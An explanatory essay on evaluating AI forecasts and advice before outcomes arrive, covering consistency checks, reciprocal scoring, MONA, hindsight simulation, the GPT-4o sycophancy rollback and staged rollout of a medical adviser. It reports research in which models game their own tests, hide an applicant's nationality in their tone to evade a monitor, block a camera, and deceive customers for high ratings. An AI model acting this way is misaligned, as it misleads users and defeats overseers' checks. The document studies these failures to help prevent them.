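Suppose a language model gives a 60% chance that more than ten billion people will be alive in July 2056, and in a separate conversation gives a 60% chance that the number will be ten billion or less. Exactly one of these will turn out to be true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 120%, so at least one of them is wrong, and anyone can see this thirty years before the outcome. If the model bought bets at its own odds, a gambler could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the population is above ten billion and the other paying $1 if it isn't. The gambler would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happened.

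Other checks involve conditional probabilities. If a model gives a 40% chance to a carbon tax by 2035, and a 50% chance that emissions halve by 2050 if the tax passes, it has to give 20% to both events happening:

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried four checks on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked for the chance of an event and of its opposite, put the same question in different words, and asked about quantities that can only move one way, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. The fourth check was Bayes' rule, which requires $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by a wide margin:

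| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A quantity that can only move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For an event and its opposite, a wide margin means the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. For Bayes' rule, a gap of only four percentage points between the two sides counts as wide, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. The researchers found that random variation between answers explained less than a fifth of the violations.

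A violation proves that a model has made a mistake, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong or how good the model is overall. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. They rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions in ways that can't affect who wins. In 0.6% of them, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

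### How far consistency tracks accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the gambler's guaranteed profit into a measure that works for ten different checks. For an event with forecast $p$ and its opposite with forecast $p'$, the measure is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-p')} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,p'}\right)$$

A consistent pair of forecasts scores 0. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.010, and the two 60% forecasts about 2056 score 0.041. Forecasts of 89% and 1% score 0.057. This pair misses a total of 100% by ten points, as 50% and 60% do, but the measure penalises errors near 0 and 100% more heavily, like the log score.

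The researchers then tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They built forecasters on eight language models and used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 from news articles, all of which had resolved by late August 2024. The table shows the correlation between each forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score. A high correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

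| Predictor of accuracy | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question in different words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Errors on a general exam predicted forecasting accuracy nearly as well as the combined checks did, so part of the correlation probably exists because better models do better in general. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how much forecasts would vary by chance, had higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional probability check looks the most promising, but it was one of the best of ten checks tested on a small set of forecasters, so some of its lead may be luck.

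The results also cover only questions that resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 further checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test whether consistency in 2024 predicted accuracy about four years ahead.

Consistency is easy to fake once forecasters are judged on it. A forecaster who always answers 50% gives the same answer however a question is worded, and their probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%. The conditional check catches this trick. If one event has a 50% chance, and a second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance of both is 25%, but this forecaster would say 50%. No consistency check can catch coherent but mistaken beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that the world's population can't exceed ten billion could give a 1% chance that it will and a 99% chance that it won't, and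 pass every time.

Attempts to make models more consistent have had mixed results. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they fit together. The system became more consistent on the checks it used, but this didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. Its violation rate fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded ones. Consistency checks therefore seem more useful for finding bad forecasts than for training models to make good ones.

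### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Comparing forecasts from different people can expose some mistakes even when each person's forecasts are coherent. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to base rewards on this comparison. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The closer the prediction, the larger the prize. The organiser can pay the prizes immediately, even for a question about the next century.

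Forecasters do best by answering honestly if they expect the other group to be honest and careful. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next hundred years. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick web search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Nobody gains by giving a different number from the other two, so all three results are stable. But if everyone knows that one of the three will do the serious modelling regardless, the others can win only by doing it too, provided that careful work leads everyone to the same number.

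The method can discourage people from using information that few others have. Someone who has read an important article in an uncommon language has an incentive to ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Whoever finds it still has to convince the rest of the group, because one person can barely move a median. Friends in opposite groups could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organiser has to keep group membership secret.

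Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, about 25 days ahead. One group could win money for accuracy, another could win money for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive for accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, typical scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better than rewarding matches with the panel.

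People therefore seem to try about as hard to match good forecasters as to be right. But the panel's members were better at these short-term questions, and it's much less clear who should be on the panel for a 25-year question.

### When the forecasters agree and are wrong

A second study shows the limits of agreement. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen leading forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American Covid deaths under 13 possible policies. The estimates were of each policy's causal effect, since forecasters were to assume that it started immediately and nothing else changed. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.83) without communicating.

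The teams' combined forecasts of deaths without any new policy were far too low. They expected 280,000 deaths in 2020, and there were just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 in 2021, and by 29 September there had already been just under 317,000. The actual 2020 total was within the range they had considered plausible, but nobody could have told from the teams' agreement that the forecast was too low.

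The ranking is harder to judge. Later studies agreed that banning gatherings of more than 50 people had a relatively small effect. The teams had ranked stay-at-home orders as the most effective single policy, and the studies found weaker evidence for those, although the order in the question was stricter than most real American ones.

Rewarding forecasters for agreement cannot catch an error they all share. If fifty demographers rely on the same mistaken birth rate, their forecasts for 2056 will match closely, and a demographer who notices the mistake will lose money by correcting it unless the others do the same. AI could make this worse, because copies of one language model do not make independent forecasts. Agreement between people and machines can also mislead, as it would have in forecasts of AI progress.

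*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) nevertheless recommends reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good early measurements are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring can at least give forecasters a reason to work carefully on questions that would otherwise earn them no reward.

### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

A prediction market normally pays out once the event has happened or failed to happen. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays out according to its own final forecast. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee, and the others earn money if they moved the forecast towards the final one. Someone who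 changes the forecast from $q$ to $q'$ when the final forecast is $r$ receives

$$r \ln\frac{q'}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q'}{1-q}$$

For example, a trader who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market closes at 80% and loses 0.17 if it closes at 40%. A trader who leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing, whereas many schemes that reward agreement also pay people who all repeat the same number without thinking.

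The proof that honesty is a trader's best strategy requires that traders be rational and start with the same beliefs, and that their pieces of evidence be independent of each other given the true answer. Enough informed people must also arrive later, or a trader could profit by misleading those who do.

Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many later clues are needed. If each trader's clue points to the right answer 70% of the time, 45 later clues are enough for the closing forecast a trader expects to be within one percentage point of what that trader really believes, whether or not the trader is honest. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that related schemes have had few tests on real people, with mixed results.

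*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of a simpler version, in which people trade as usual and the organiser settles all bets at the last price. It compares such a market to a bubble, because the asset is worth only what other traders will pay. It also describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took far longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. Those prices had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected the real results to decide their pay. The prices' accuracy is therefore no evidence that a market works when traders know the results will never affect what they are paid.

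### Scoring the reasoning behind an answer

Process supervision scores the steps that lead to an answer. The AI research organisation Ought (2022) illustrated it with an AI adviser on trades, product launches and hiring. A developer could train the adviser on business returns, but a hiring decision might not get a score for years. With process supervision, a human supervisor uses AI tools to examine each decision thoroughly and judges it in advance. A compromise is to use the supervisor's judgement to produce several good options, then have a separate program choose between them by predicting their long-term results.

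Ought argued that process supervision makes machine learning useful for long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, where developers can't get outcomes to train on. It also expected the method to be safer in the long term, because a system has less incentive to manipulate a measure of outcomes that doesn't affect its training.

A reviewer who reads the reasoning behind an answer can catch a false premise, a missing step or a mistake in arithmetic. It's much harder to catch an argument that is reasonable at every step and still wrong. The case for the heart drugs tested in CAST was like this, and an expert scoring it before the trial would probably have approved it. A system can also learn to write convincing arguments instead of sound ones, or show the reviewer reasoning that doesn't determine its answer.

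### How MONA rewards each step

Google DeepMind researchers tested a version of this idea called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". *Thoughts on process-based supervision* treats it as a newer name for what Ought had described. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a step includes everything that follows from it. A system can therefore learn to take an early step only because it makes a later test easier to cheat. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each step only on

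$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the step improves the prospects for later. What actually happens later has no effect on the reward for that step. The researchers designed MONA to prevent cheating, but it also removes the wait, since the overseer can judge a step as soon as the system takes it.

In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for writing the tests depended on whether each test was correct, but not on whether the tests covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as cases that all had the same answer. It then passed them with code that didn't solve the task. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough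 set.

The second experiment used simulated loan applications. A model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model with ordinary training learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but called the same finances a serious concern when the applicant was English. The monitor rarely detected this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

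In the third experiment, a simple grid game, a player had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The player learned under ordinary training to block the camera with one box so it could score with both, but with MONA it pushed in a single box as intended.

### What MONA costs

Training with MONA discourages good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably have marked it down. The researchers expect a system trained with MONA to earn less measured reward almost by definition, and they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

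The experiments can't show how large this loss would be in practice. In the programming and loan tasks, the extra reward from ordinary training came from cheating, so losing it was an improvement. The experiments included nothing like AlphaGo's move. The loss may also be smaller than it looks in a slow domain, because ordinary training would have to wait years for the results that reveal a brilliant strategy.

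The quality of MONA's training depends on the overseer's foresight. In the grid game, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's judgements. When the errors were large, the player also had to learn from several steps of real reward to do the task, but it could still do the task without cheating. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that prediction markets, tournaments or whole research projects could supply the overseer's judgement, so a developer could combine MONA with reciprocal scoring.

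### Ratings that come before the consequences

MONA can't help when a single answer is enough to mislead the person who rates it. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest adviser says so, and the customer leaves a lukewarm rating. A dishonest adviser says one model has 8K, so the customer buys it and gives five stars. The rating depends on how the customer expects the television to perform, and the adviser has influenced that expectation. Training on such ratings rewards false optimism, even if nobody intends it to.

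*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) measured this effect with simulated customers who consulted a language model as an adviser. Each customer had a requirement and a choice of three products, but only the adviser could see all their features. The customer asked questions, then bought one product or none. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and judged which conversation in each pair gave better service. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train an adviser based on a smaller model, Llama-2-7B.

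They scored the customer's real benefit separately. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase didn't meet the requirement got −1. For a suitable purchase,

$$U = \frac{\text{lowest price of any suitable product}}{\text{price the customer paid}}$$

A customer who paid $1,850 when another suitable television cost $1,500 would therefore get 0.81.

During training, ratings rose and utility fell. On a scale from −1 to 1, the final adviser had an average rating of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71. Since no result is worse than −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. On average, customers would have done better by buying nothing. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained advisers to recommend restaurants and online courses.

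### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

Something similar may have happened in ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made the model's answers too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the answers flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

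The warning signs before the release were weak. The update did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

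OpenAI's first explanation, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller and more cautious account, the company said it believed that several changes in the update had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The episode therefore fits Liang and colleagues' explanation but doesn't isolate the cause as their experiment does.

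OpenAI noticed the problem within days because flattery is visible in the conversation itself. If the update had instead given confident but poor advice about careers or pensions, users might have kept rating it highly for years. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' doubts block a release even when user ratings are good.

### Showing evaluators a simulated result

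Liang and colleagues' remedy is to have the evaluator rate the advice only after seeing a simulated consequence, so that nobody has to wait for the real one. After the customer chooses a television, a language model simulates what happens next, for example that the customer gets home and finds it doesn't have 8K. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS.

| Basis for the ratings in training | Average rating | Average utility |
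|---|---|---|
| Immediate impression | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Result simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Result simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The adviser became more honest and received lower ratings. When no television had 8K, it said so. It also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although the researchers had trained it only on shopping.

They then tested two advisers, based on the slightly larger Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of the advisers, decided whether to buy and rated the adviser from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the adviser again, and buyers could return the product.

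| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the honest adviser. The study is good evidence that real people, as well as simulated ones, fail to notice bad advice when they receive it. But the purchases were imaginary and the participants learned the result within minutes, so the study can't show how well the method works for advice with slow effects.

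### How accurate the simulator has to be

Liang and colleagues claim that the simulator can be imperfect, and their results support this for shopping. The adviser's own model simulated results less accurately than the larger one, but training with it still raised utility from −0.71 to 0.12. They explain that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the adviser tells the customer, so the adviser can't get a better rating by distorting the facts. This is true only if the simulator's instructions leave out the conversation. Otherwise the adviser could claim that a television has 8K resolution, and the simulator might repeat the claim.

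Removing the reward for deception doesn't remove the simulator's own mistakes. Suppose a cheap roofing material saves $1,000 now, but one roof in five fails after fifteen years at a cost of $10,000. The material loses $1,000 on average:

$$1{,}000 - 0.2 \times 10{,}000 = -1{,}000$$

A simulator that leaves out the failures will show a saving every time. Evaluators will approve the recommendation, and training will teach the adviser to recommend the material more often. The adviser deceives nobody, but its customers still lose money. Training also favours whichever recommendations the simulator overrates most, as it does with any flawed surrogate.

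A simulator for the shop needs to know little more than whether a television has a certain feature. Slow advice needs a much longer simulation. Liang and colleagues prove that looking $N$ steps ahead measures the difference between two strategies to within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst rewards per step, and $\gamma$ is how much the next step counts compared with the current one. If each year counts 90% as much as the year before and rewards run from 0 to 1, five years of hindsight can leave an error of 5.3 out of a possible 10. Thirty years would reduce it to 0.4. But this result takes it for granted that the events the evaluator sees are accurate, which is hardest to achieve over thirty years.

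Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight for a different reason. In another version of their loan experiment, they replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulated result. A fixed copy of a model made a decision on each rewritten application, and that decision's score became the reward for the rewriting. The model in training again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone, because this led the fixed copy to make higher-scoring decisions. Farquhar and colleagues argue that advanced systems will be safer if overseers judge plans in advance and use other methods to catch flattery.

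The two experiments differ mainly in whether the outcome measure was right. In the shop, utility captured what the customer wanted, so steering customers towards high utility was harmless. In the loan task, the outcome measure rewarded discrimination, and simulating it taught the model to discriminate. Hindsight simulation therefore seems better suited to advice whose purpose is easy to state, such as finding an 8K television, than to advice on a pension or national policy, where a simulator could leave out a harm nobody has thought to measure.

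## Limiting the damage while the outcome is pending

Reviewers and simulators can both approve bad advice, so people who act on advice before its outcome is known need a way to limit the damage. One procedure is to calculate how many people the advice will affect before the first outcomes arrive, work out which decisions can be reversed, release the advice in stages, monitor early signs of trouble, and decide in advance what would stop the release.

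An imaginary hospital group plans to use an AI adviser to recommend a cast or an operation for patients with broken bones. It will advise on 1,000 patients a day, and a scan 180 days later will show whether the bone has healed. Healing fails in 5% of patients when doctors choose the treatment and in 7% with the adviser, but nobody knows the adviser's rate yet.

### Calculating the exposure

Exposure is the number of decisions made on untested advice before the first outcomes arrive. If the adviser handles $r$ patients a day and each outcome takes $D$ days, the exposure is

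$$E = rD = 1{,}000 \times 180 = 180{,}000$$

Of these patients, 12,600 will fail to heal, compared with 9,000 if doctors had chosen. Releasing the adviser to everyone on the first day therefore harms about 3,600 more people before the first scan.

The hospitals can't know the size of the rise in advance, so they should use the largest rise they consider plausible. They can also use it to calculate how many patients to allow, given the number of extra failures they will accept. If the largest plausible rise is two percentage points and they will accept at most 50 extra failures, they can use the adviser for $50 / 0.02 = 2{,}500$ patients before the results come in. Patients still waiting for a scan have immature outcomes, so they don't count as healed.

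### Decisions that the hospitals can reverse

A surgeon can still operate if a bone isn't healing in a cast, but can't undo an operation. The hospitals could therefore start by following the adviser only when it recommends a cast. This would reduce the harm from bad advice but leave the adviser's recommendations to operate untested.

Larger decisions about the adviser can be harder to reverse. Suppose the hospital group could save money by closing the specialist team that now chooses treatments. It gains $10 million if the adviser turns out to be good and loses $8 million if it doesn't, because it would have to rebuild the team. If the chance that the adviser is good is 60%, closing the team now is worth

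$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 8 = 2.8$$

million dollars on average, which looks better than never closing it. But the group can also wait for trial results and close the team only if they are good. If waiting costs $1 million of the savings, this is worth $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$ million.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about whether to develop or preserve a natural area. Someone who preserves the area can still develop it later, but development can't be undone. Preserving it therefore has extra value if better information is coming, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. In the hospital example, waiting is worth $2.6 million more than closing the team now.

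The extra value depends on the hospitals learning something while they wait. Without new results, they would close the team later with the same 60% chance of being right, and they would have lost some savings for nothing. They can't learn how well patients heal under the adviser while it is switched off, so they have to use it on some patients while keeping the team.

A reversible decision can also become harder to reverse over time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

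A long feedback delay makes this dilemma worse. If every patient gets the adviser's recommendation for 180 days, doctors get out of practice and managers reassign staff before the first scan. The hospitals can reduce this problem by having doctors keep choosing the treatment for a random share of patients, who also serve as a comparison group.

### Releasing the advice in stages

The size of the first stage depends on how many outcomes the hospitals need to detect a harmful rise. With equal numbers of advised and comparison patients, each group needs about

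$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}{\delta^2}$$

patients, where $\delta$ is the rise in the failure rate and $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For a rise from 5% to 7%, $n$ is about 2,200. If the hospitals already knew the doctors' failure rate exactly, about 1,000 advised patients would be enough, but a rate from past years may not apply to this year's patients.

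The table compares four ways to get 2,200 outcomes. It assumes that the hospitals can find comparison patients elsewhere if they advise all their own patients.

| Release | Result arrives | Patients advised by then | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day, without a pause | Day 182 | 182,200 | 3,644 |
| 1,000 a day for about two days, then a pause | Day 182 | 2,200 | 44 |
| 50 a day, without a pause | Day 224 | 11,200 | 224 |
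| 50 a day for 44 days, then a pause | Day 224 | 2,200 | 44 |

Treating twenty times as many patients a day brings the result only 42 days sooner, because most of the wait is the 180 days before each scan. Without a pause, even treating 50 patients a day causes five times as many extra failures as necessary.

The releases in the second and fourth rows cause the same number of late failures, but the slower one is safer if the adviser also makes mistakes that show up quickly. If a fault takes a week to notice, the slower release has affected 350 patients by then, while the faster one has affected all 2,200. Patients who arrive over 44 days are also more varied than those who arrive over two, since an icy weekend could bring in many people with broken wrists.

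A good result from the first stage doesn't justify releasing the adviser to everyone. Even if both groups had the same failure rate, the result would be compatible with a rise of up to about 1.3 percentage points, or 13 extra failures a day at full volume. A second stage could look for a smaller rise:

| Stage | Advised patients | Rise it can detect | Result, counted from the start of the stage | Extra failures from that rise |
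|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 50 a day | 2,200 | 5% to 7% | Day 224 | 44 |
| Second, 500 a day | 31,200 | 5% to 5.5% | Day 242 | 156 |

The hospitals can learn more from fewer patients by first running the adviser without acting on it. Doctors record their own choice, and staff compare it with the adviser's. Suppose the two disagree about one patient in ten. The adviser can't affect the other nine, so a two-point rise in the overall failure rate means a 20-point rise among the patients they disagree about. If the usual failure rate for those patients is also 5%, the hospitals need only about 50 of them in each group. Randomly following the doctor or the adviser in these cases alone would cause about 10 extra failures instead of 44.

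### What waiting costs when the advice is good

Caution also leads to avoidable failures if the adviser is better than the doctors. If it lowers the failure rate from 5% to 3%, a full release would prevent 20 failures a day, or 4,480 in the 224 days before the first stage's results arrive. The first stage prevents only 44 of these, so 4,436 people suffer a failure that the adviser could have prevented.

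Whether to wait therefore depends on how likely the advice is to be good. Let $p$ be the chance that the adviser is two points better, and assume that otherwise it is two points worse. A full release of bad advice causes 3,600 more failures than the first stage does. The full release leads to fewer failures on average if

$$4{,}436\,p > 3{,}600\,(1-p) \quad \Rightarrow \quad p > 45\%$$

This calculation gives equal weight to failures the adviser causes and failures it prevents. If the hospitals give five times as much weight to harm they cause, the threshold rises to 80%. The calculation also leaves out the effect on doctors' skills and assumes that the trial always gives the right answer. Still, starting small doesn't necessarily harm the fewest people.

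When the advice is good, a faster first stage means fewer preventable failures during the wait. At 500 patients a day, the result would come around day 184 instead of day 224. With 20 preventable failures a day, those 40 days would spare 800 people. The hospitals have to weigh this against the faults they would catch early with a slower release. Chick, Forster and Pertile model a similar choice for new medical treatments, counting the benefit to patients in the trial and the cost of switching treatments. In their model, the best trial design depends on the length of the delay.

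### Why stopping a trial early saves less when results are late

Researchers often stop a clinical trial early if the first results are clear enough. In a group sequential test, they analyse the results at several planned points and stop if the difference crosses a limit they set in advance. When results are immediate, this reduces the average number of patients by 24% with two analyses and 34% with five, according to *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (Hampson and Jennison, 2013).

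Late results weaken this method because the trial keeps treating patients whose results haven't come in. Hampson and Jennison call these pipeline patients. They describe a stroke trial that measured recovery after 90 days. The safety board recommended closing recruitment after 140 results, and by then another 89 patients had incomplete records.

The loss depends on the ratio

$$\text{delay ratio} = \frac{\text{delay before each result}}{\text{time needed to recruit all the patients}}$$

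As this ratio rises from 0 to 0.25, the saving in patients falls by about half, partly because the trial has already recruited many of its patients by the first analysis. Results from the pipeline patients also seldom change the conclusion.

Pipeline results, which arrive after a trial stops recruiting, can still cause confusion. Hampson and Jennison give the example of a trial that stops because its test statistic reaches 2.4, above the limit of 2.3. The last results then come in and the statistic falls to 2.1. If the researchers have no rule for this case, it's unclear whether they can report a success. Hampson and Jennison propose setting two limits in advance, one for stopping recruitment and another for the final decision after all the pipeline results are in.

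For the hospitals, the delay ratio is 180/44, or about 4, so recruitment ends long before the first result and stopping early can't save anyone. To bring the ratio down to 0.25, they would have to spread the 2,200 advised patients over 720 days, at about three a day, and the full result would not arrive until day 900. A small trial followed by a pause is simpler and much faster.

Early stopping still shortens a trial when delayed results mean it no longer reduces enrolment by much. In an example based on the stroke trial, with a delay ratio of 0.3, a trial without interim analyses took 484 days. A design that aimed only to save time took 360 days on average, a saving of 124 days, compared with 123 days when results were immediate. Using a related early measurement can also recover some of the lost reduction in enrolment, while the final conclusion still concerns the late outcome.

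### Monitoring a system before the outcomes arrive

While they wait for the outcome, staff can check whether the adviser's patients, recommendations or confidence have changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a way to combine such checks for systems that detect fraud or assess credit and medical risk. The proposal lists seven kinds of early signal, including unusual inputs, changes in the system's scores, disagreement between models, and how often staff override decisions.

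The method produces a score for how far people can rely on the current evidence. For fraud detection, it is

$$S = A\,(0.2\,C + 0.3\,F + 0.3\,R + 0.2\,P)$$

Here $C$ is the share of recent decisions with confirmed outcomes, $F$ is how fresh those outcomes are, $R$ is the system's accuracy and $P$ is how closely current cases resemble the earlier ones. The factor $A$ lowers the whole score if there are too few outcomes or accuracy is too low. Before the outcomes arrive, the early signals provide estimates of $R$ and $P$.

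Solozobov tested three of the seven signals on 590,540 online purchases over 182 days, using the first 30 days as a reference and altering the data in the five periods that followed. The monitor reacted in all five periods when noise made the purchases look different, but in none when only the labels changed. In the label test, the true score had fallen to 0.008 by the last period, while the monitor still estimated 0.294, the same as if nothing had changed.

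The successful detections are also weaker evidence than they look. In the first period with added noise, the fraud model's accuracy score was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. The monitor correctly detected that the inputs had changed, but the change did no harm. A hospital that switched off its adviser at every such alarm could lose a good adviser for no reason.

The score depends heavily on Solozobov's choices. In a simulation where the data did not change, it still fell below 0.5, the level below which Solozobov classes evidence as insufficient, after about 32 days. But Solozobov had set the weights and the rate at which evidence goes stale, and had deliberately used a simple fraud model with low accuracy. Solozobov accepts that each organisation would have to calibrate the method, and recommends regular checks against real outcomes because no combination of early signals can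 detect every failure.

The hospitals' adviser has been worse than the doctors since the first day, so a monitor that looks for changes would not detect the problem. They need an early signal that lets them compare advised patients with the others. An X-ray after six weeks, for example, could show whether new bone is forming. It would give a first warning by day 86 instead of day 224, although the X-ray is a surrogate and can be wrong.

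### Correcting the adviser gently

Adjusting the adviser every day once results arrive can make it worse, because each scan reflects the adviser as it was 180 days earlier. Suppose the adviser recommends operations for 10 percentage points too many patients, and each day staff correct 1% of the error that the latest scans reveal. For the first 180 days of corrections, the scans all show an error of 10 points, so staff lower the rate by 0.1 points a day, or 18 points in total, which is 8 points too far.

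The rate is now 8 points too low, but the scans still show it as too high. Staff keep lowering it for another 100 days, until it is 13 points too low. The error has changed direction and grown, and later swings will be even larger.

A standard equation describes this kind of correction:

$$x'(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the error at time $t$, $\tau$ is the delay and $k$ is the share of the observed error that staff correct per day. The error dies out only if

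$$k\tau < \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

At the limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink, so $x(t) = \cos(\omega t)$. The left side of the equation is then $-\omega\sin(\omega t)$ and the right side is $-k\cos(\omega t - \omega\tau)$. A cosine shifted by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two sides match when $\omega = k$ and $\omega\tau = \pi/2$, which gives $k\tau = \pi/2$. Weaker corrections make the swings shrink, and stronger ones make them grow.

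With a delay of 180 days, staff have to correct less than 0.87% of the observed error a day. In the example they corrected 1% a day, so $k\tau$ was 1.8. To avoid overshooting at all, they need $k\tau$ to be at most $1/e$, or about 0.37, which limits them to 0.2% a day. At that rate the adviser would still be 3.4 points off after 360 days.

Staff can correct faster if they keep track of changes that the scans don't show yet. If they have already lowered the rate by 10 points, they should wait to see the effect before lowering it again. The limit applies only to repeated adjustments, so if the adviser is clearly harmful, the hospitals can switch it off at once and return to the doctors' choices, whose failure rate they know.

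### Deciding in advance what would stop the release

The hospitals should write down their stopping rules before the first patient, because by day 224 many people will have reasons to continue. Setting the rules early also prevents staff from testing for a difference every day and stopping at the first significant result, which would raise a false alarm much more often than 5% of the time.

A plan for the first stage could look like this, with days counted from the first patient treated on the adviser's recommendation:

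1. For a month beforehand, doctors record their own choices and nobody acts on the adviser's.
2. The adviser then handles 50 randomly chosen patients a day for 44 days. Doctors choose the treatment for an equal number of randomly chosen comparison patients.
3. A named doctor can switch off the adviser immediately, and must do so if a review panel attributes a death or serious injury to its advice.
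4. If the six-week X-rays show a gap larger than an agreed limit, the hospitals add no more patients and offer earlier scans to those already treated.
5. On day 224, the hospitals stop using the adviser if the advised group has at least 31 more failures than the comparison group.
6. If the gap is smaller, they go on to the second stage instead of a full release.
7. They keep a record of every recommendation, so that they can find and help the patients affected, and settle any question of liability.

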